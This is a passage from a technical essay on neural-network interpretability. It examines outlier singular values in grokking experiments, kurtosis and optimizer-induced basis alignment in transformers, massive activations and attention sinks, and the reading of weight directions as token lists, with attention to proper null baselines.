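|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digits with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the GPT-2-style model, outliers began to appear around the time the test loss started rising from its minimum. The exact number of outliers depends on the checkpoint. The digit classifier averaged 2.3 outliers across all three layers during grokking and 34 during anti-grokking, based on five checkpoints from each phase.

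The number of outliers distinguishes the phase before grokking from anti-grokking. These phases are hard to tell apart by accuracy alone, because in both the networks do well on training data and badly on new data. But anti-grokking comes last, so the outliers might reflect long training rather than overfitting. The digit classifier with weight decay trained for just as long and still developed a few outliers, although its accuracy on new pictures fell only slightly. A network trained for equally long on enough data to avoid overfitting would be a more informative control.

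### Why these outliers are not correlations

The expected number of Prakash and Martin's "correlation traps" depends only on the set of weight values in a layer. Scrambling a trained layer destroys its learned arrangement, but shuffling the scrambled layer produces the same matrices with the same probabilities as shuffling the original, so both layers have the same expected number of traps. Despite the name, the outliers therefore can't come from correlations between weights.

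A check in the paper supports this, although Prakash and Martin present it as a test of robustness. They filled each matrix with independent random draws from the layer's weight values instead of shuffling the weights. The anti-grokking networks averaged 33.8 outliers with these draws and 34.0 with ordinary shuffles. The histogram of the weights is therefore enough to reproduce the count.

The two most likely sources are a nonzero mean and extreme weights, since both can produce outliers in pure noise and shuffling removes neither. In the 4,096-by-1,024 example, a mean just above 2% of the standard deviation or a single weight about 45 standard deviations from zero is enough to produce an outlier.

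To add an outlier to a matrix, an extreme weight must be (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations from zero, while a mean needs to be only 1/(NM)^(1/4) standard deviations from zero. As the matrix grows, a single weight must therefore be more extreme to add an outlier, but a smaller mean is enough. A mean can add at most one outlier, whereas each extreme weight can add its own.

In an earlier paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin prove that one large weight can keep the largest singular value above the noise edge after any shuffle. A column is at least as long as its largest entry, and the largest singular value is at least as large as the length of any column. So if one entry is larger than the noise edge, the largest singular value is too, wherever the shuffle puts that entry. They call this a "pure-magnitude" signal. In the example matrix, their proof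 requires a weight of about 96 standard deviations. They describe this as the exact threshold for an outlier, but by the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 45 is enough.

The earlier paper also reports extreme weights in the digit classifier, including one in the 200-by-784 first layer that reached −14.78 during anti-grokking. Based on the initialization settings, the layer's weights started with a standard deviation of about 0.165, which puts this weight about 90 starting standard deviations from zero. The threshold for a matrix of this size is about 20 standard deviations. Training may have increased the standard deviation, but it would have to be more than four times its starting value for this weight to fall below the threshold.

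### What the controls rule out

The earlier paper's conclusion describes the traps as disturbances of the weight matrix that cause a large shift in the mean of the weights. A nonzero mean can itself produce an outlier, so the later paper tests whether the traps can be explained by the mean alone or by a few extreme weights. Prakash and Martin edited one anti-grokking digit classifier in several ways, shuffled the weights of each version 50 times and counted the outliers across its three layers. When they edited the largest weights, they changed as many in each layer as that layer had traps.

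| Edit before shuffling | Mean number of outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
| Change the largest weights by the same total amount as removing the traps would | 37.6 |
| Set the same largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

Subtracting each layer's mean removed about two outliers. It could hardly have removed more than three, because each mean accounts for at most one. So the means may explain a trap in some layers, but not most of the 38 outliers.

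Setting the largest weights to zero changed only about 38 of the network's 198,800 weights but removed 40% of the outliers. Prakash and Martin emphasize the outliers that remained and conclude that traps are more complex than a few very large weights. Those 38 weights aren't the whole explanation, but the remaining outliers also appeared in shuffled matrices, so they must come from the values of the other weights. If hundreds of weights are extreme, zeroing the top 38 leaves most of them in place. Zeroing also lowers the standard deviation and therefore the threshold, so weights that were just below the threshold can become new outliers.

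A better test would cap every weight at a fixed size, subtract the mean, shuffle, and repeat with lower caps. If extreme weights are responsible, the outliers should disappear once the cap is well below the threshold. This prediction is less reliable for the classifier's last layer because the theory is for large matrices and that layer has only ten rows.

The bulk of the shuffled spectrum did not look like Gaussian noise either. After removing the outliers from the first layer's shuffled spectrum at the end of training, Prakash and Martin found that the rest still fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law worse than any of 1,000 Gaussian reference matrices treated in the same way. Because the matrix was shuffled, this is further evidence that the weight values have an unusual distribution, not that they are correlated.

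Prakash and Martin defend their method by pointing out that kurtosis rose with overfitting in the language model but not in modular addition, while the number of traps rose in both. This is a good reason to prefer traps to kurtosis as a warning sign. However, both measures summarise the same histogram. The number of weights beyond the outlier threshold would be a closer competitor to the trap count, and it is quicker to compute and needs no shuffle.

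### Removing the traps

Outliers that come from a few extreme weights could still be harmful. To test this, Prakash and Martin removed traps and measured the effect on the network. They reduced the outlying singular value in each shuffled matrix, then used a saved record of the shuffle to return every weight to its original position.

These edits depend partly on chance. An outlier's singular vectors are concentrated on the row and column of an extreme weight, so removing the outlier mainly shrinks that weight but also slightly changes others in the same shuffled row and column. Those other weights come from random places in the original layer and would be different under another shuffle.

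Starting from one anti-grokking checkpoint of the digit classifier, they continued training for 3,000 passes through the data under three conditions.

| During further training | Accuracy on new pictures | Outliers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 50.75% | 37.8 |
| Edit the largest weights | 58.92% | 10.6 |
| Remove the traps | 64.46% | 2.2 |

Removing traps clearly helped this network. But editing the same number of large weights, with changes of the same total size, produced about 60% as much improvement, and accuracy was higher where fewer outliers remained. These results are consistent with extreme weights having caused most of the loss in accuracy, and with trap removal shrinking them more thoroughly. Capping all large weights during training would test that explanation. Accuracy also stayed well below its earlier level, which was about 89% during grokking in a similar run with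 smaller starting weights.

Prakash and Martin report that removing some traps makes predictions worse and removing others has almost no effect, so not every trap is harmful. To rank traps without test data, they fed random inputs to the network and measured how much its output probabilities changed when they removed each trap. This score correlated strongly with the measured change in test error, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. The score shows how much a trap affects the output, but labelled data is still needed to tell whether the effect is good or bad.

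The paper also counts traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, and finds many in some layers. Prakash and Martin describe these counts as exploratory and did not test whether removing the traps changes the models' behaviour. They also warn against using trap counts as a general measure of overfitting or safety.

The controls on the digit classifier can't establish what causes the outliers in these much larger models. The mean weight must be about 5% of the standard deviation to produce an outlier in the classifier's first layer, but 2% is enough in a 4,096-by-1,024 matrix. Since a nonzero mean adds only one outlier per matrix, the other traps in a matrix with many must have another source, most likely extreme weights. Anyone with the published weights could check this by subtracting each matrix's mean and counting the weights beyond its threshold.

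## Kurtosis and basis alignment: rotation tests and training experiments

Shuffling leaves kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis needs a separate null value. For vectors, this value usually comes from random directions, because a network's vectors should look randomly oriented if its structure is unrelated to individual coordinates.

### The kurtosis of a random direction

To draw a random direction in d dimensions, take d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and divide them all by the length r of the list. Each Gaussian number gᵢ is then r times the entry uᵢ of the resulting unit vector. The length and the direction are independent, so

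E[gᵢ⁴] = E[r⁴] × E[uᵢ⁴].

The left side is 3 and E[r⁴] is d(d + 2), so the average fourth power of an entry is 3/(d(d + 2)). Adding up all d entries gives the expected inverse participation ratio, a common measure of how concentrated a vector is:

E[Σuᵢ⁴] = 3/(d + 2).

The squared entries average 1/d, so the kurtosis is d times this ratio if we ignore the mean of the entries, which is close to zero. The expected kurtosis is then 3d/(d + 2), or 2.992 for d = 768.

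The inverse participation ratio is 1 when a single coordinate holds the whole vector and 1/d when all d coordinates share it equally. Researchers therefore often treat 1 divided by the ratio as the number of coordinates in use. A random direction in 768 dimensions has no preference for any coordinate, yet this number is about 257, so a count near a third of the coordinates is not by itself evidence of a sparse code.

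The kurtosis of a sample of n Gaussian numbers has a standard deviation of about √(24/n). That is 0.08 for 4,096 numbers, 0.18 for 768 and more than 0.5 for 64, a common width for an attention head. The distribution is skewed, so values far above 3 are more common than values equally far below it. Someone who picks the highest kurtosis among thousands of singular vectors should compare it with the highest among equally many random directions.

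Kurtosis also depends on width when there is a real outlier. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *From Attention to Activation* that the kurtosis of a vector with one dominant coordinate and Gaussian noise in the rest grows in proportion to the width d. In their GPT-2-style models, the average kurtosis of the first token's activations rose from 314 at 60 million parameters to 1,657 at 1.4 billion. Larger models are usually wider, so some of that increase would occur even if the outlier made up the same share of the vector in every model.

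### Pooling and definitions

The kurtosis of a whole matrix can be high even when no row has heavy tails. Suppose half the rows of a 512 × 512 matrix are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half are Gaussian with standard deviation 3. The average fourth power is 3 × (1 + 81)/2 = 123 and the variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the pooled kurtosis is 123/25 = 4.92. Each row has a kurtosis of about 3, and the excess comes entirely from the difference in scale between rows. The pooled value would still look highly significant, because the sampling error with 262,144 weights is only about 0.01. Computing the kurtosis of each row separately avoids this problem.

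Pooling can also hide heavy tails. If one row in a hundred has a kurtosis of 50 and the others have 3, all with the same variance, the pooled value is only 3.47. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes language models in which small blocks of numbers had heavy tails although the kurtosis of the whole array was moderate.

The kurtosis of activations depends on whether it is computed across coordinates or across tokens. For example, a residual stream might have 768 coordinates that each vary across tokens as Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 50 for one coordinate and 0 for the rest. The kurtosis across coordinates for a single token is about 450, but the kurtosis of the unusual coordinate across tokens is 3 because it is Gaussian like the others.

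We can now replace that coordinate with a random direction that is active on 1% of tokens and, when active, adds about 10 to a typical coordinate. The kurtosis across the coordinates of any one token is still about 3, but the kurtosis of a typical coordinate across tokens is about 27. Kurtosis across coordinates can therefore detect basis alignment, while the kurtosis of one neuron across inputs mainly shows that something is rare. The kurtosis of the weights is a separate measure, since it involves no inputs.

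Papers also use different formulas for kurtosis. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) follows earlier work on outliers and computes it without subtracting the mean. By that formula, a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a kurtosis of 1.72, so the usual null value of 3 doesn't apply.

### Rotating the axes

A rotation baseline replaces the theoretical kurtosis of 3 with a measurement on the network. The researcher multiplies the vectors by a random orthogonal matrix and computes the kurtosis again. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so if the kurtosis falls to about 3, the original value came from how the vectors lined up with the coordinate axes.

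Rotating a weight matrix does not change its singular values, so a matrix can have large outliers in its spectrum without any basis alignment, or strong alignment with an ordinary spectrum. A study that finds both has two separate pieces of evidence.

Rotating only the inputs also preserves the norm of each row, so the matrix with two kinds of row would still have a pooled kurtosis of about 4.92 after the rotation. The unchanged kurtosis correctly indicates that its inputs show no alignment.

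Rotating both sides mixes the rows too, but even then the result isn't always 3. For a large matrix, the expected pooled kurtosis is approximately

3 + 6 × Σsᵢ⁴ / (Σsᵢ²)²,

where the sᵢ are the singular values. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value has a kurtosis of about 9 in random coordinates, because each entry is the product of two Gaussian numbers. An update with eight equal singular values has 3.75. Comparing low-rank weights with 3 would therefore exaggerate their alignment, and comparing them with rotated copies would not.

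The researcher should repeat the test with many rotations, because one may not be enough. If the activations of a thousand tokens all point in nearly the same direction, a single rotation sends them all to nearly the same new direction, and their average kurtosis then has the sampling error of one vector, not a thousand.

### Outliers where none should exist

Basis alignment is most surprising in the residual stream. Blocks read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and changing those matrices to match would leave the network's function unchanged, as long as no other operation treats coordinates individually.

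Large language models have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied these coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier across 131,072 tokens.

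That threshold is arbitrary, so they also computed the kurtosis across coordinates for each token and averaged it over tokens. If the stream stores each feature in a random direction, the coordinates are sums of Gaussian numbers and the kurtosis should be 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They note that a kurtosis of 3 would not rule out a privileged basis, since features with Gaussian activations could also produce that value.

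Normalization was the first suspected cause of the heavy tails. It rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block and usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single factor for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, but the tails were as heavy as before or slightly heavier.

Next they considered whether keeping large and small values in separate coordinates might reduce rounding errors, since computers store numbers with limited precision. They rotated the trained model's stream, adjusted the matrices and measured the loss again. The change was tiny compared with the baseline loss of 3.02, and smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starts.

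They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, all the blocks shared a rotation, so they computed in one set of coordinates while the stream between them used another. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both. In the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in, but with separate rotations they almost disappeared there too.

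So the model can reach its normal loss without aligned outliers, and the alignment builds up when many blocks train in the same coordinates. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer causes the alignment, but they did not test this directly.

### Changing the optimizer's coordinates

Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent, because Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves along the gradient, about 18 degrees from the first axis. Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it moves at 45 degrees. If we rotate the axes to line one up with the gradient, Adam's first step is along the gradient too.

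Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which also averages past gradients. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. The SGD model lacked outliers even though it trained for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

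They regard this as conclusive. It is strong evidence for that model, but SGD differs from Adam in other ways besides its treatment of axes, such as how fast different parts of the network learn. A cleaner experiment keeps Adam and changes only the coordinates in which it works.

Kaul and colleagues built such an optimizer, called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They combined it with a change to attention called softmax-1. Normally the attention weights in each head must add up to 1, even if no token is relevant. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator,

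exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ)),

so that a head can give almost no attention to anything. The table shows average kurtosis for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters.

| Attention and optimizer | First token | Other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| Standard, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

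Rotating the optimizer removed most of the kurtosis on ordinary tokens but had little effect on the first token. Changing attention did the reverse. There seem to be two overlapping problems, which an average over all tokens would have mixed together. With both changes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a kurtosis of about 3 everywhere and slightly lower perplexity than the standard version.

Other results in the paper don't fit the claim that Adam is the main cause. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis unchanged, at 436 for the first token and 170 for the others, and only combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 removed the high kurtosis. Even with softmax-1, a GPT-2-style model had a kurtosis of 381 when its normalization used a separate scaling factor for each coordinate, compared with 3.0 when it used a single factor.

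This helps explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement from changing the normalization. Either Adam or the separate factors can give the coordinates a special role, so removing only one may change little.

A model with OrthoAdam, a single normalization factor and standard attention had a kurtosis of 323, which is more puzzling. If the rotations were complete, training would treat all directions alike and the expected kurtosis would be 3. A complete rotation for a 768-by-768 weight matrix would need about 350 billion entries, so the rotations probably act on smaller pieces of the gradient, which may leave some dependence on the original axes.

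In the same set of experiments, SGD with momentum and eight times as much training gave a kurtosis of 5.0 and a perplexity of 25.3, compared with 140 and 26.6 for Adam. Without momentum, the kurtosis was 3.2 but the perplexity was 33.4, so that run alone couldn't show whether a model can perform well without outliers.

### Learned rotations and similar inputs

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a different kurtosis. They computed each neuron's root mean square sⱼ across all inputs and then took

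Kurt = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))².

This measure is 1 when all neurons are equally active and d, the number of neurons, when a single neuron dominates. After a random rotation, it is close to 1 if the activations spread over many directions and about 3 if they all lie along one. The null value is therefore between 1 and 3, depending on the network.

They tested SOAP, an optimizer that finds suitable rotated coordinates during training and runs Adam in them. They also designed an "Outlier Protected" block, which removes the standard normalization, shrinks each block's contribution to the stream and limits the size of the attention scores. The table shows models with 125 million parameters, all trained at the same learning rate. Its last column gives perplexity after quantization, which compresses the model by storing weights and activations in 8 bits. Outliers make quantization harder because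 the few available values must cover a much wider range.

| Block and optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Outlier Protected, Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.6 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

Training the standard model with the SOAP optimizer greatly reduced its kurtosis and improved its predictions, but the new block did nearly as much with ordinary Adam. The researchers attribute extreme outliers to combining Adam-like optimizers with the standard placement of normalization. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 with the new one, at the same loss.

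Weakening Adam's adjustment for individual weights reduced outliers too, though in the 7-billion-parameter model it also slowed learning considerably. In an image classifier that Adam and SGD trained at similar speeds, SGD still produced fewer outliers, so slow learning doesn't explain SGD's lower kurtosis.

He and colleagues also connect outliers to tokens becoming too similar. Let X hold the activations of n tokens in d neurons, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. The matrices XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same sum of squared entries, which gives

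n²d × Kurt + (squared overlaps between neurons) = (squared overlaps between tokens).

The token overlaps on the right-hand side include each token's overlap with itself. If all the tokens are similar, the right-hand side is large and the kurtosis can be larger. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the one whose average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8.

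However, a rotation leaves the right side unchanged and brings the kurtosis down to 3 or less on average. Token similarity therefore allows large outliers but can't explain why they line up with the coordinates. He et al. found that the link between token similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer works in the original axes.

Training produces the high kurtosis of standard language models, and several groups have reproduced this effect. But it is poor evidence about what the models learned from text, because models trained in rotated coordinates, with the same architecture and text, can predict just as well without most of the kurtosis. Training a network with Adam on text whose words are in random order would help show how much the text contributes to the kurtosis.

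### Larger models and fine-tuning

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested whether these results hold in longer training, using 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Their optimizer, Muon, replaces the singular values of each matrix's update with 1, which turns USVᵀ into UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient only rotates this update, so Muon has no preferred axes.

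| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon for every matrix | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| The same, with a single normalization factor | 67 | 11.2 |
| The same, with an added projection | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the stream. Training only the embeddings with Adam, for speed, brought back most of the outliers. The added projection is a learned matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the network, with another at the output. It starts as a random orthogonal matrix, so Adam no longer trains the embeddings in the stream's coordinates. Park and colleagues then trained the full version on a trillion tokens, and outliers still didn't appear.

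Once outliers exist, changing the optimizer seems to do little. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image model originally trained with AdamW (a common version of Adam), and large outliers remained even when they used Muon. The discussion under Caples and Neuhaus's post had included a similar prediction for SGD, on the grounds that an optimizer with no preferred axes has no particular tendency to undo existing alignment. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned with Adam and Muon. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on two.

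Chavan and colleagues trace outliers to the largest singular values of the weights. In the fifth layer of SigLIP2, the top singular direction accounted for 93% of the contributions to the largest activation, compared with 5% in the same layer of CLIP, an earlier, less extensively trained model. But in the first layer of SigLIP2, the top three directions accounted for only 6%, so the explanation doesn't cover every layer.

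A large singular value also can't produce an outlier coordinate by itself. It makes the layer's output longer, but a rotation can spread that same length over many neurons or concentrate it in one. With a singular value of 10.8, a unit input along the matching direction changes each neuron by only about 0.2 if the output direction is spread evenly over 3,072 neurons. It changes a single neuron by 10.8 only if the output direction lies along that neuron.

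Chavan and colleagues see the increase from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2 as evidence that long training with AdamW causes outliers. But those models differ in more than training length. The activations also come from inside the blocks, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the nonlinearity gives individual neurons a special role as well as the optimizer.

### What outlier coordinates may do

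*BERT Busters* (2021) tracked the normalization weights of a small BERT model through training. Unusual values began to emerge after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall, and the paper suggests that they might be a sign that training is complete. This timing alone is weak evidence that outliers serve a function, because Caples and Neuhaus's SGD model had no outliers and reached the same loss as their Adam model.

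The evidence is better for the function of massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation. They differ from coordinates that are moderately large on every token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the research and describes them as nearly independent of the text, acting like built-in constants. They can distort null models built from activations.

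These tokens often serve as attention sinks, which attract much of the attention regardless of their meaning. A head can attend to a sink harmlessly when nothing relevant is available. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained how this happens in LLaMA-2-7B in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*. Normalization turns a token with massive activations into almost the same vector across texts, with a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. The query and key matrices then make other tokens attend to it strongly. The value matrix shrinks the vector almost to zero because it lies along directions with tiny singular values, so the attention adds very little to the residual stream.

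When Chen and colleagues replaced the sink token's vector with an average computed in advance, the model performed as well as before. The vector therefore has a function but carries no information about the particular text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence of this from seven Llama and Qwen models, where more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text.

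Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether attention sinks require massive activations. The sink ratio measures how common these sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra step after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra step, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
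| Separate function for each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Without the largest activations, sinks were about as common or more so, and perplexity was no worse. Park and colleagues also found sinks in their model without outliers. The size of the activations also depends on training details that don't improve the model. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose above 12,000, while perplexity got slightly worse and sinks became less common.

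These experiments show that a language model can predict text well without developing massive activations. A standard model may still depend on the ones it develops, just as the image classifier with frozen random layers depended on those layers.

The function of a sink also doesn't explain basis alignment in the residual stream. A sink needs a large, nearly constant vector, and a rotated copy of that vector would work equally well if the matrices that read it were rotated too. The sink's function can explain why some tokens have such long vectors, but the concentration in a few coordinates needs another explanation, such as Adam or separate normalization factors for each coordinate.

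Individual coordinates in an attention head can have a function. Many models mark word order by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position, with a different speed for each pair. Chen and colleagues found that two coordinates supplied about 75% of the positive attention score for sinks. Those two formed a pair in about 80% of cases, whereas two coordinates chosen at random from 128 would form a pair less than 1% of the time. The pairs also tended to be among the slowest-rotating, so the match between queries and the sink hardly changes with distance. The architecture treats coordinates differently here, and the alignment fits the head's task of attending to the sink from any distance.

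Rotating MLP neurons would also change what the network computes, which gives researchers a better reason to use kurtosis there, for example to find neurons that promote particular words. But Adam trains those weights in the same coordinates, so some of their kurtosis could still come from the optimizer. Training the same network with SOAP or OrthoAdam would show how much of it comes from Adam.

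## Reading meaning from weight directions

A statistic such as kurtosis can show that a direction in the weights is unusual, but not what the direction does. In language models, a quick way to guess its function is to translate the direction into words.

The unembedding, which normally converts the final activations into logits, accepts any vector of the same length as the residual stream. Matrices that write to the stream are full of such vectors. A researcher can therefore take a direction v from the weights, compute a score for every token,

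scores = W_U v,

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, and read off the tokens with the highest scores. If they are "dog", "puppy", "kitten" and "vet", the direction seems to promote words about pets.

For a neuron in an MLP (the step that processes each word separately), v is the neuron's vector of output weights. For an attention head, researchers usually multiply the value and attention-output matrices and take the singular vectors of the product. Reversing the signs of both an input direction and its output direction leaves the matrix unchanged, so each singular vector gives two lists, one from each end of the ranking.

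Reading a weight direction as a list of words takes no text and no extra training. For that reason, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes the singular vectors of MLP weights as a less compute-intensive alternative to sparse autoencoders. But a word list doesn't account for the later blocks, any of which could change or cancel what the direction contributes.

### Readable lists in GPT-2

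Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied the method to singular vectors in 2022, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks with 16 attention heads each. One head in block 22 had directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Other heads gave punctuation patterns or lists with no visible theme. The first singular vector of a matrix usually separated the most common tokens from the rarest.

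They then labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, 40 in each block, and accepted a direction's token list if roughly 70–80% of the tokens fitted one theme. The share of accepted lists rose with depth. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found a theme in about 70–80% of them. Directions with smaller singular values were harder to interpret by hand, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline in interpretability. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

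As a baseline, Millidge and Black made lists from random Gaussian matrices and saw no semantic structure in them. This is a sensible null model, since the singular vectors of such a matrix point in random directions. But they reported only an impression, not a rate. Someone who knows which lists are random may judge them more strictly, and a labeller that invents themes would find some in random lists too. Mixing random lists with the real ones, without telling the labeller which were which, would have given a false-positive rate to compare with the 70–80%.

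They also deleted the "fire" direction and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The word's probability fell much more than when they deleted other directions from the same head. This result was partly guaranteed, because they had identified the direction by its high score for "fire", and block 22 is so close to the end of the network that little can alter its contribution.

### Why random directions give related words

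Similar tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction that gives one of them a high score usually gives the others high scores too. For example, if the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8, the two tokens' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across random directions.

If "dog" scores four standard deviations above average by chance, it is near the top of a 50,000-token vocabulary. The expected score for "puppy" is then 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so "puppy" has about a 40% chance of being in the top 20, compared with 0.04% for an unrelated token. One high score can therefore make several related tokens likely to rank high too, even though the direction has nothing to do with pets.

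Readers make this worse by accepting many kinds of theme, including animals, capital letters, word endings and French, which gives each list many chances to pass. The random lists that Millidge and Black looked at suggest that the effect isn't strong enough to make most random directions in GPT-2 Medium readable, but it does make a few related words at the top of a list weak evidence.

Random directions may also be too easy a baseline to beat. Trained matrices write more strongly to some parts of the residual stream than to others, and their singular vectors tend to point towards those parts. Drawing random directions with the same bias would show whether the individual singular vectors have any structure beyond that bias.

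### Scores for real and shuffled matrices

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the comparison. The logit lens reads activations directly through the unembedding. The tuned lens first applies a linear translation, trained separately for each layer so that the layer's activations predict the model's final output. An appendix tests both lenses on weights.

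They scored each list of k tokens by how similar its members are:

I = (1/k²) Σ E(tᵢ)·E(tⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens and E(t) is the token's vector, scaled to length 1, in a separately trained set of embeddings called BPEmb. The sum includes each token paired with itself, so even a list of completely unrelated tokens scores about 1/k, or 0.05 for 20 tokens. A score therefore means little until there is a null value to compare it with.

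Belrose and colleagues made the null by shuffling the weights of each matrix, one attention head at a time. The table gives mean scores for four kinds of direction in a small Pythia model.

| Direction | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, right singular vectors | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| MLP output, singular vectors | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
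| MLP neurons, input weights | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| MLP neurons, output weights | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The real averages are all higher, but for the MLP's singular vectors the difference is tiny. The difference is largest for the attention heads, but when Belrose and colleagues plotted the distribution for the heads, most singular vectors were no more interpretable than those of shuffled matrices. A minority in a long right tail scored much higher and raised the average. They report similar distributions for other kinds of weights.

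Comparing lenses by their raw scores can also be misleading. For the attention heads, switching to the tuned lens raises the real score by 0.050 and the shuffled score by 0.046, so more than 90% of what looks like a large improvement in readability also occurs in matrices with nothing to read. This is probably because the learned translation stretches some directions far more than others, so random vectors end up pointing in similar directions and produce similar, plausible-looking words.

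The tuned lens's remaining advantage is small and uneven. Belrose and colleagues write that the gap between real and shuffled scores is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in their results it is smaller for three of the eight kinds of direction they tested. The eight include the query-key matrices, whose real scores match those of the value-output matrices to four decimal places. These are different matrices, so the match is probably a copying error. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models.

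These results don't directly refute the finding that GPT-3 classified 70–80% of directions as readable. Millidge and Black labelled only the directions with the largest singular values, and they used GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The similarity score also misses some lists whose tokens share a grammatical role but not a meaning. Still, the shuffles show that a trained matrix can contain a few very readable directions among many that are no more readable than random ones.

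### Neurons that promote or suppress words

Kurtosis can identify readable directions without anyone judging words. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine between each neuron's output weights and every token's unembedding vector, then calculated the kurtosis of each neuron's cosines. A neuron that strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest has a high kurtosis. One such neuron raised the logits of years between 1700 and 2050, and another lowered the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. The skew of the distribution, which measures its asymmetry, distinguishes neurons that raise logits from those that lower them.

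This kurtosis is computed over tokens rather than coordinates, so it avoids the problem with Adam. Rotating the residual stream and the unembedding together would leave every cosine unchanged. The kurtosis under the null needn't be 3, though, because the token vectors form clusters. Computing the kurtosis for random directions with the same unembedding would give the right null value.

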